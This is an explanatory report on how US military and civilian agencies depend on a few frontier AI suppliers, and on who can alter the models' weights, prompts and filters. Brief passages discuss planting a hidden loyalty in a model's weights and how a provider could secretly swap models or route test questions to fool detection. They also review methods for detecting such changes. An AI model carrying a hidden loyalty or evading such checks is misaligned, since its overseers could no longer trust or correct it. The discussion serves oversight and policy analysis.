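# Government and military dependence on a few AI model suppliers

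## How a government obtains a language model and who can change it

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, such as an answer, a summary, a plan or software. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, make frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Between 2024 and 2026 these models spread through the US military, US civilian agencies and some allied governments. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) runs a platform called GenAI.mil. More than 1.3 million of its personnel used the platform in its first five months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. Troops use AI services for planning, logistics and targeting.

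Armies have always depended on contractors. A ship or an aircraft keeps roughly the capabilities it had on delivery, but a language model's capabilities may change. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal study of how the Pentagon buys AI, Trope counts nine references to retraining models in the department's fifteen-page August 2025 guide to such purchases. The guide leaves open who would do the retraining. This is a large gap because a company that can alter or switch off a model on which thousands of officials rely has some power over the government. Officials who can make the company alter the model also have some power over everyone it serves.

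### From the supplier to the desk

Anthropic's Claude reached military users through third parties. For a time, it was the only chatbot from a leading AI company on classified networks, The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* reported. The main route was Maven, a platform made by Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Palantir is an integrator, a contractor that builds a supplier's model into a government system. Anthropic is the supplier, the company that trains the model. There is usually also a cloud company between the supplier and the integrator, which owns the computers. The integrator provides the system to an agency, whose officials use it.

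When a supplier trains a language model, it produces the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The supplier can change them by training further, which takes months for a new model and perhaps hours for a small adjustment. Nobody can read billions of weights the way they would read a rulebook, so users would learn of a change only from a notice or from different answers. The supplier also writes a usage policy, a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model and that the officials using it may never see. These terms usually change by negotiation over weeks or months, and changing them does not alter the model.

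A supplier's control over its model after handing over a copy depends on the cloud company. AWS's *Data protection*, part of the manual for Amazon's model-hosting service Bedrock, says that Amazon keeps a separate account for each supplier in each region and copies the supplier's software into it. The supplier cannot access that account, the logs or customers' prompts. To change the model, it would have to deliver a new version and rely on Amazon to install it. But the supplier keeps some influence by contract. In Amazon's documentation for its European government-grade cloud, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that automated tools may look for breaches of the supplier's use policies as well as Amazon's own, and AWS's *Data retention* says that some suppliers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access to their models.

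The cloud company often also runs the safety filter, which is separate software that scores or blocks a model's inputs and outputs. Its operator can tighten or loosen it in minutes without changing the model's weights, and users see at most a refusal. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, most customers need special approval to switch off the default filter completely, according to an answer on Microsoft's help site. Filtering is also on by default in the government edition, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service and features in Azure Government*, but Microsoft leaves more of the monitoring for misuse to the agency.

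An integrator typically writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's request. Users do not normally see these instructions. Editing them takes minutes, and the change applies from the next request. The integrator also decides which documents and tools the model can access, and can send requests to another supplier's model without changing the interface users see.

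The agency can open or close accounts immediately, and it negotiates the contract terms. Its power over the model's behaviour depends on what it bought. According to the Pentagon's guide, as Trope quotes it, the ability to retrain a model or modify its behaviour depends on the model's weights. Trope notes that a contract for a service may leave the government unable to change the model directly. The Pentagon has had this problem with hardware. In 2006 congressional auditors reported that the Air Force wanted to maintain its C-17 transport aircraft in government depots but lacked the rights to the technical data it needed.

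### Three forms of delivery

A cloud service needs a security authorisation before agencies can use it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets many agencies reuse a single review, though an agency may still ask for more (Federal News Network, *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms*, 2025). The Pentagon treats FedRAMP as a minimum and adds its own Impact Levels (IL). According to Akamai's *What Is IL5?*, IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, IL5 adds national security systems, and IL6 covers classified information up to Secret. These reviews assess how a service protects data, not what a model will answer, and the service can still change after it is authorised.

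The chain is shortest when an agency uses the supplier's own online service. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface had gained FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level, and that agencies could buy them directly or through a reseller, Carahsoft. Agencies could use the company's most powerful models, including GPT-5.5, and OpenAI would add features through a notification process. Agencies benefit by getting new models soon after everyone else, but the supplier runs the weights, the filter and the access system on its own service and can change any of them centrally.

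Models hosted in a government cloud change more slowly. In Azure Government, Microsoft fixes a model's weights once the model is generally available. It retires each version 18 months after the launch in the commercial cloud, so a version that reaches the government cloud late is available there for less time. Microsoft notifies agencies at least 60 days before a retirement and again at least 30 days before, and the old and new versions overlap in the government cloud for about 30 days. An agency can accept automatic upgrades or stay on one version, but Microsoft warns that a deployment that has opted out of upgrades stops working on the retirement date. When Microsoft retired a version of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 wherever a matching offering existed, so an official who had missed the notices could have started using a different model without knowing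 it.

In some cloud arrangements, the supplier stays much more involved in running the system. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that, for classified work, the company keeps its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that this includes running and updating classifiers, a kind of safety filter. It is therefore hard to tell who controls the filter on a model in a government cloud without reading the contract.

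On-premise hosting means running a model on machines that the government itself controls, often on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the public internet. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which does nuclear weapons research, announced that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a Vox account that an OpenAI representative brought in the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. Google sells a packaged version of this arrangement, and Forrester's *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation* describes its air-gapped equipment at IL6 as part of a 2025 Pentagon award. A supplier cannot push an update across an air gap or switch the model off from outside. Because frontier models age quickly, an air-gapped model soon becomes outdated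 unless someone carries in a new one.

The usual division of control looks like this, though a contract can move any cell.

| | Supplier's online service | Copy in a government cloud | Air-gapped or on-premise copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier, at any time | Supplier makes new versions; cloud company installs them | Supplier makes new versions; government decides whether to install them |
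| System prompt | Supplier, with additions by the agency | Integrator or agency | Integrator or agency |
| Safety filter | Supplier | Cloud company, or supplier by contract | Whoever runs the machine |
| Access | Supplier for the whole service; agency for its own accounts | Cloud company for the whole service; agency for its own accounts | Government |
| Usage policy | Supplier can enforce it by cutting access | Supplier depends on the cloud company to enforce it | Supplier can sue or refuse the next version |

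### Leverage in two directions

A single point of control is one person, office or company that can change or stop a system for all its users. Examples include the supplier of an online service and the administrator of an air-gapped machine. Such control is pre-positioned leverage if someone acquires it before a conflict and can use it once the conflict begins. A company that sells an agency a useful tool also acquires the ability to take it away in a crisis, even if nobody planned this.

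A supplier has leverage over a government because it can refuse a use, withhold the next version or end the service. US procurement law limits this leverage. Trope explains that the standard disputes clause requires a defence contractor to keep performing diligently while a dispute is pending, and that stopping would probably put it in material breach. Stopping would also damage the performance record that officials consult when they award later contracts. But the Pentagon increasingly buys AI through "other transaction" agreements, which are not subject to the rules that make the clause mandatory.

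The executive branch has leverage over a supplier because it is a very large customer and has legal powers that other customers lack. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reports that Pentagon officials pressed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to offer their models on classified networks without the usual usage restrictions. The officials argued that the military should be free to use commercial tools in any way US law permits. Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for autonomous weapons control or domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a company's products from its procurement, and Anthropic went to court. An executive branch that wins such a dispute gets a model with fewer limits on its use and no longer faces a supplier that might object to a particular use.

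A faction inside the supplier or the government poses a separate danger, because it could change the model without the institution's approval. In three incidents in 2025, users of the platform X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's side blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the other. Government departments also have staff with administrative access. On-premise hosting removes the risk from the supplier's employees but not from the government's own administrators, and probably leaves fewer outsiders watching them.

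### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

How much a government's reliance on a particular model matters depends on who can change the model's behaviour, who can withdraw the service, how fast the government could replace it, and who would notice a change.

One party rarely has full control over a model's behaviour, since different parties may hold the weights, the prompt and the filter. Someone could also shape that behaviour before delivery by training the model to have a hidden loyalty, a disposition to serve a particular person or group that the model does not reveal in ordinary use. The loyalty would remain in the weights even if the government ran the model on an air-gapped system. Parties may also dispute what a supplier can still do after delivery, as Anthropic and the Pentagon have in litigation over Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers.

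A supplier bound by the disputes clause may have the technical means to stop an online service but no right to use them. With an on-premise copy, the supplier may have the right to withdraw the model but no means of doing so, because the copy can keep running after the licence ends.

To replace a supplier, the government must admit a new one and move the work to it. Newer entrants told Reuters, according to Republic World, that the Pentagon had cut the time needed to bring a company's AI onto secret and top-secret networks from 18 months or longer to under three months. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that even for unclassified work, ChatGPT was approved only after months of security testing. Moving the work has taken longer than the fastest admissions. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a risk in March 2026, and *DOD poised to move all classified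 AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the classified migration was about to finish, which is about seven months for a fast-tracked effort. Staff and contractors told Reuters they were reluctant to give up tools they thought better than the alternatives. Such reluctance contributes to lock-in, where changing supplier takes so much time or money that the buyer stays. Lock-in can begin early. At Los Alamos, according to a Vox account quoted by van der Weij, a man named Grider "was surprised how fast people became dependent" on the new model.

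Customers can't easily tell when a model has changed. Azure customers can look up their model's version number, but that number comes from the cloud company. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether outsiders could detect a provider secretly substituting one model for another in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of compressed copies of the same models, but accuracy stayed near 50 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Asking a model what it is did not help much, because a system prompt can usually make it give a false name. A dishonest provider could also recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

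Some providers release data that allows better tests for changes. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these providers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send the single letter "x", average the reported value for each token, and compare the averages from two dates. If randomly reshuffling the samples seldom produces a gap as large as the observed one, the model has probably changed. In laboratory tests, their method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks of one service would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. They then monitored 189 commercial services from 10 providers for over four months and flagged more than thirty likely changes.

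Many services do not report these values. Cai and colleagues found that, as of March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon's Bedrock did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output and costs a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. Its developers tested it on 131 services. An agency could run either kind of check on its own systems, and on a machine it controls it could also compare the stored weights with a fingerprint taken on delivery. Outside researchers cannot do any of this on a classified network. Chauvin and colleagues do not try to separate the causes of a change, so an alarm from their test could result from a new graphics driver or a planted instruction, and somebody with access would have to find out which.

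## The Pentagon's model contracts and the GenAI.mil platform

The Pentagon gained access to language models in stages between June 2025 and August 2026. A company could hold an agreement for months before any official could use its model, and several signatories mainly sell cloud computing or chips. A list of signatories is therefore a poor guide to which companies' models the department depends on.

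### The awards of 2025

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it gave contracts with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI. The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised every option in all four contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*. The companies would compete for individual task orders, as Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reported, so an award did not guarantee a company the full amount.

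The office wanted "agentic" workflows, in which software takes actions such as booking a hotel instead of only writing an itinerary. It did not specify the missions. The sums were small for both sides. OpenAI had just reported annualised revenue of $10 billion, and the contract's full ceiling was about 2 percent of that. Losing such a contract would hardly have hurt the company, which suggests that the department's leverage over its suppliers comes more from its legal powers than from these awards.

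The awards did not give everyone in the department a chatbot. The office already offered some staff a toolkit of several commercial models through an Army programme, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* names NIPRGPT, CamoGPT and AskSage as three other tools that came before GenAI.mil. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He blamed the low number on unclear rules and said staff had not known where to find the tools.

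### Nine months with one supplier

GenAI.mil opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The Department of War presented it as the first of several frontier models that would be available to all military personnel, civilian employees and contractors (*The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform*, 2025). The platform can handle controlled unclassified information at Impact Level 5 (IL5). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the workforce that he expected everyone to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). The launch was hasty, and some staff did not know about the project when it went live, according to DefenseScoop reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

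The Department of War planned to add more suppliers quickly. *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, which the department published later in December, gave early 2026 as the target for adding xAI's Grok. On 9 February 2026, the department announced a partnership to add ChatGPT. It had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but dropped that plan after the dispute over usage limits. Neither Grok nor ChatGPT appeared on the platform until 31 August, so Gemini was its only frontier model for 265 days.

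Tucker gives the fullest explanation for ChatGPT's delay. Work on a version for controlled information began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to deploy it in early July. The military needed an environment separate from the commercial service, which meant finding computing capacity, tracking users and their security conditions, compiling the data the model would draw on and anticipating what people would ask. A former defence official who took part in such tests called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment, and the National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out.

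Grok took about eight months to go from agreement to launch and missed its early 2026 target. The Department of War gave no reason for the delay when it announced the launch, but Grok's makers presumably faced similar checks, since Grok has the same IL5 accreditation. Google may have had a head start because it runs its own cloud, and Washington Technology reported that one of its cloud products had already met the stricter IL6 standard in June 2025.

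Public statements made the supply look more varied than it was. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) said in February that the company was joining "the other frontier AI labs" on a platform "used by 3 million" people, when the platform had one lab's model and just over one million users. In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) relayed a report that GenAI.mil already hosted products from OpenAI, SpaceX, Nvidia and others on classified networks, although the same article noted that OpenAI was still planning its July rollout. The companies had signed agreements for classified work, but that did not mean their models were on GenAI.mil.

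During these months, Google or the department could have left the platform without a model by withdrawing one product. Since 31 August, users who lose one model can switch to another. Having three models also makes some changes easier to notice, because users can now get what Lopez called "a first, second and third opinion". This check is weak unless somebody regularly compares the answers, and the three models could all be wrong in the same way.

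It is less clear who can change the answers. A defence official told Tucker that engineers had kept the military version of ChatGPT separate from the commercial model, so an update to the public service need not reach it. In its launch announcements the department did not explain who installs new weights or writes the system prompts. Answers can also change while the weights and prompts stay the same. Gemini for Government uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it draws on Google Search results when composing a reply. According to BGR, the system uses stored search results by default, and some service members worried that these could contaminate its answers. Whoever selects or ranks the stored pages can influence what officials read, even if the model's version number does not change. Under the December agreement Grok was to supply "real-time global insights" from X, a social network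 in the same business group as Grok's developer. The department did not mention that feature when it launched Grok in August.

### How many people use GenAI.mil

The department usually reports the cumulative number of people who have used the platform at least once. This total had passed one million by 9 February 2026, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. In April, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that an official had publicly cited more than 1.2 million "discrete users". The department then reported more than 1.3 million on 1 May and, in a Department of War notice, more than 1.6 million in June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, gave almost 1.7 million at the start of July. The total had barely changed by 31 August, when the department reported over 1.7 million out of a workforce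 of more than 3 million.

The running total includes people who tried the tool once and gave up. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day". The running total was then between 1.3 and 1.6 million, so his claim would mean that nearly everyone who had ever opened GenAI.mil used it daily. That is unlikely, because the department reported "tens of millions of prompts" from 1.6 million people over the first six months. Even 99 million prompts would be about 62 per person, or roughly one every two working days. Michael was probably counting everyone who had started using the tool.

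The latest figures are from September 2026, when MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reported that Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, put use at up to 2 million people a week. Graham's (2026) *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* put the number slightly higher. If Stanley counted people the same way as the August total, a couple of hundred thousand or more must have joined in about three weeks, after almost no growth over the summer. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok could explain the jump, but so could a change in how the department counts. Harper's (2026) *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users' as Pentagon pushes forward* covered heavier use the same week. Half a million people would be about a quarter of Stanley's weekly number, and they would probably be the first to notice if the service stopped.

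Most of the known uses are office work. Michael mentioned job descriptions and an annual report to Congress that staff could draft in five hours instead of 200. He said he meant "the average employee", not troops in Central Command. OpenAI and Pentagon officials told Tucker that they did not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat. By these accounts, losing the platform for a week would delay a lot of paperwork but would not stop an operation.

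The dependence is likely to grow, though. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform by early 2026. In June the department moved GAMECHANGER, a tool for searching its policy documents, onto the platform. Stanley wants to extend GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, where an interruption would matter more.

Staff have also built things on the platform that would be hard to move. By June they had created more than 100,000 custom agents, which are chatbots set up for particular tasks, and the department's own releases cite hundreds of thousands. Gemini was the only frontier model available at the time, so most of these agents presumably depend on Google's tools. ChatGPT has its own projects and custom assistants, and Grok has "playbooks", which the department promotes as a way to store institutional knowledge. A unit that switches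 products may have to rebuild whatever it has made, so adding more products does not remove lock-in. One defence official, whom BGR quotes from DefenseScoop, described GenAI.mil as "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

One month after the launch, Hegseth signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). It was one of three coordinated memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth made GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects and set the goal of giving three million people access to leading American models "at all classification levels". He also changed the department's terms for buying those models.

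The "any lawful use" clause became a department-wide requirement when Hegseth ordered the under secretary for acquisition to put standard language to this effect into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even if the supplier's usage policy prohibits it. Hegseth's reason was that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

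The argument for the clause is that Congress, the courts and elected leaders should decide what the armed forces may do, rather than a company's private policy, and that commanders cannot rely on a supplier that might reinterpret its policy during an operation. The argument against it is that the law may not cover what a new technology makes possible, or may be out of date. The executive branch's lawyers also make the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier that has signed the clause can no longer cite its usage policy if it disagrees. Much depends on how well courts and Congress can see what the military does with the models, and on classified systems they see little unless someone tells them.

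Like any contract term, the clause does not change the software. A model trained to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them, and a safety filter will keep blocking them, until someone alters the model or the filter. The department could therefore have the right to use a model for some purpose and still need the supplier's engineers to make that use possible. To reduce this dependence, it could write technical obligations into the contract or choose models that refuse less often.

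Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make them a primary criterion in procurement. He also barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. Suppliers who want the business have a reason to train their models to do well on such a benchmark, so the staff who write it have some influence over a model's behaviour before the department buys it, even though they never change the weights themselves.

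In the memorandum, Hegseth also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this another primary procurement criterion. ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil 203 days after the partnership was announced. Updating an approved product should be faster than admitting a new supplier, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives a rough sense of how much the department would have to speed up. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not behave as intended. He set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into statute.

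Fast updates matter because an old model may be much less capable than the one an adversary is using. But the 30-day target also affects who controls the system, because the supplier's latest training decisions reach the military within a month. Testers have at most four weeks to find a fault or a planted behaviour in each new version, and would have more time to get to know the model if the department stayed on one version. The target also makes slow suppliers less attractive bidders, which gives companies a reason to shorten their own tests.

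Hegseth also told programme managers to require modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for an outside company to connect its own component without the main contractor's help. If managers enforce this, the government could replace a model inside a larger system without asking the integrator's permission. The requirement would help less with the agents and playbooks on GenAI.mil, because a shared interface does not convert what staff have built in one supplier's product for use in another.

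### Eight companies for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements to bring AI onto classified networks. The agreements cover IL6 and IL7, the latter a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle, and gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". That wording is close to the January clause, but it comes from a press release rather than a contract, and the terms that OpenAI and Google accepted need separate treatment.

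The first announcement that morning named seven companies, and Oracle joined a few hours later. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were already under contract while others were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The department did not disclose the sums involved or when the models would become available. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the military would use the tools.

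The eight companies do different jobs, although officials described them all as "frontier" AI companies. Michael distinguished open-source providers, proprietary model companies and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS. The Pentagon knows OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (whose AI business, formerly xAI, makes Grok) and Reflection mainly as model makers. Reflection is a start-up that *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) describes as a maker of open-source AI. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle chiefly provide the cloud. Oracle promoted its agreement as a way for the department to keep adopting the best AI available without lock-in, a claim that fits its business of hosting other companies' models. Nvidia chiefly makes chips. Some of the cloud and chip companies also develop models, but the department did not specify whether it would use those.

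| Company | Main role | $200 million award in 2025 | Model on GenAI.mil in September 2026 | Classified agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Models and cloud | Yes | Gemini, since December 2025 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Models | Yes | ChatGPT, since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Models | Yes | Grok, since 31 August 2026 | Yes, as SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Models | Yes | None; the Pentagon dropped its plan for Claude | No |
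| Reflection | Open models | No | None | Yes |
| Microsoft | Cloud | No | None | Yes |
| AWS | Cloud | No | None | Yes |
| Oracle | Cloud | No | None | Yes |
| Nvidia | Chips | No | None | Yes |

The companies on the list are not fully independent of each other. Nvidia has invested in Reflection, and Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud. An agency with agreements with both Microsoft and OpenAI could therefore be relying on a single family of models. The second agreement would give it some protection if one company's data centres failed, but much less if the model itself were faulty.

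Michael defended the agreements by telling CNBC that the department had learned from its conflict with Anthropic that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Accounts differ on how reliant it had been. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* reported that Claude was the only AI tool the department had permitted in classified settings. But Washington Technology had reported in July 2025 that Microsoft's cloud versions of OpenAI's models already had approval at the highest classification level. Both accounts make sense if OpenAI's models had permission but few classified users. Claude was already in use through Maven. If so, the department had an approved alternative but had not moved its work there, and approval alone did little to reduce its dependence.

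A shortage of computing capacity could cause the same problem again. Michael said in June that secret and top secret work has to run in an air-gapped cloud that only the department can use, not in commercial data centres. He called capacity a concern, and the Pentagon was asking for close to $30 billion in the 2027 budget for AI supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. If the cloud cannot keep several large models running, some of the eight agreements will only give the department an option to install a model later, and in an emergency it would first have to find machines to run it on.

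### Measuring the concentration

Economists often measure how far a market depends on a few companies with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. To calculate it, one takes each supplier's percentage share, squares it and adds up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring each supplier's share gives large suppliers much more weight than small ones. If one model handles everything, the index reaches its maximum of 100², or 10,000. Three models with equal shares give about 3,333. If one has 80 percent and two others have 10 percent each, the index is 6,400 + 100 + 100 = 6,600. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration. The 80-10-10 split is equivalent to about 1.5 equal suppliers, so usage spread across three models can be more concentrated than an even split between two.

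The index for frontier models on GenAI.mil was 10,000 from December 2025 until 31 August 2026 because Gemini had no competitor there. The shares since then are not public, so the figures of 3,333 and 6,600 are illustrative. Gemini had a head start of almost nine months and many custom agents, so an equal split was unlikely in the first weeks. But many staff already knew ChatGPT from private use and may have switched to it quickly. The department could settle the question by publishing how many prompts each model receives.

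With three suppliers, GenAI.mil would score at least 3,333 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of market concentration, even if their shares were equal. The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. However, these guidelines are about prices and competition, and do not set a safe level for military dependence.

The index also depends on what one counts. Eight companies with equal shares would give an index of 1,250, which looks reassuring. Counting only the four main model makers, also with equal shares, would double it to 2,500. If all four ran their models in the same company's cloud, the index for hosting would be 10,000, and that company could control access to all four makers' models, whatever their shares.

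Shares of prompts also treat every task as equally important. A model that receives 10 percent of a network's prompts might handle travel forms, or it might be the only model that planners have connected to their targeting data. The index would be the same in both cases, but the military could manage much longer without the model that handles travel forms.

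## Civilian agencies: near-free licences and federal rules on model behaviour

Civilian agencies had a choice of suppliers before the Pentagon did. By the end of September 2025, more than two months before GenAI.mil opened, they could get frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for a nominal price. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, arranged the deals. That year the White House also began to set rules on how the models the government bought should answer. The low prices may have made agencies more dependent on the suppliers, but the rules gave the executive branch more power over these companies.

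### A dollar or less

GSA launched its OneGov programme in April 2025 so that the government could buy technology as a single customer. Agencies had often paid different prices for identical products because each negotiated alone. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* reported nearly two dozen deals in about nine months, including ones with Microsoft and Uber.

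On 6 August 2025, OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* announced that any executive-branch agency could get ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. MeriTalk reported that the deal also included training and 60 days of unlimited use of OpenAI's advanced models. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*) that the earlier government price was $191 per user a year, at which an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year.

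Anthropic followed within days and opened its offer to Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. Reports differ on whether it charged $1 per user or per agency. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini for Government and also discounted its cloud services. In September xAI offered Grok for $0.42 per organisation, which GSA (2025) advertised as its lowest price and longest term so far.

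By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, giving about 3.4 million people access to the tools, according to a GSA official quoted in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Gives US Agencies 50% Off Models, Ending $1 Per Year Deal* (2026) said ChatGPT alone had 3.5 million users, but GSA (2026) gives that number for everyone with access under all its AI agreements, whether or not they use the tools. OpenAI claimed just over a million government users, including state and local staff.

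GSA also estimated that these agreements saved about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each employee with access. That is more than twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence, so GSA must have counted other products or used higher list prices. The savings are real only if agencies would otherwise have bought the same tools for the same people, and many probably would not have.

### After the first year

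The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were all due to expire on 30 September 2026. GSA handled each one differently.

| Supplier | First offer | Last day of the first offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency | 30 September 2026 | 50 percent off usage until 31 December 2028 |
| Anthropic | Claude for $1 | 31 October 2026, after a one-month extension | 40 percent off usage, with no end date announced |
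| Google | Gemini for $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027, after two extensions | Same price so far |

The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements require no minimum purchase and charge by the token, so an agency pays for the text its staff send and receive. OpenAI also waived its usual fee of $15 per user a month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The waiver saves an agency with 1,000 users $180,000 a year. Accounts are still free, but an agency now pays more as its staff use the model more.

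The suppliers may have set near-zero prices to make agencies dependent on them. A company can sell below cost until customers have built their routines around its product, then raise the price because leaving has become expensive. If the suppliers planned this, one would expect prices to rise after the first year and agencies to pay them instead of leaving.

Two of the three suppliers raised their prices after use had grown quickly. Anthropic said use of Claude across federal civilian agencies had grown about twentyfold in a year, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* described agencies as contending with "dependency on promotional pricing". It also cited the analyst firm Gartner's warning that token prices make costs hard to predict, because suppliers do not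 clearly explain how they count and bill tokens. An agency that cannot forecast its bill will find it harder to judge whether a rival would be cheaper.

The most specific sign of lock-in comes from the Department of Health and Human Services. In October 2026 it announced plans to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026). The department may have found that its staff could no longer easily do without Claude, or it may have compared the models during the discounted year and preferred Claude.

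GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition. The new terms partly support this. An agency can stop using ChatGPT at any time without owing OpenAI anything, and can try Claude or Gemini immediately. A supplier certain that its customers could not leave would have had less reason to promise them half price for 27 months. Some agencies also used the OneGov offers to negotiate their own contracts outside GSA, so they evidently still had bargaining power. The increase was not hidden either, since the GSA official had said in August that prices would "eventually increase".

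The offers therefore worked much like free trials that turned into paid accounts. It is too early to know whether they produced lock-in, because agencies have been paying for only a few weeks. If agencies keep using a model just as much when a cheaper one of similar quality is available, that would be good evidence of lock-in. A NASA procurement official already calls AI a "necessity", but an agency can need AI without depending on a particular company's model.

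Contracts without a minimum also do little to reduce the cost of rebuilding tools that staff have made in one product, as they have on GenAI.mil. But the budget office's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 gives agencies separate instructions on avoiding lock-in.

### USAi, a shared platform

GSA also runs USAi, a platform it opened in August 2025. Staff at participating agencies can use several suppliers' models through one government website, and their agencies can compare the models before buying.

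USAi users can switch models easily, as on GenAI.mil, but the platform also gives one office more power. An agency that orders through OneGov decides whether to keep its own account, while GSA decides which models everyone on USAi can use. NDTV Profit reported that GSA ordered Claude's removal in 2026 during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, then reversed the order after a court injunction. Whoever writes the system prompts on such a platform could also give every model the same instruction, and users would be unlikely to notice the change by comparing answers.

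### "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality"

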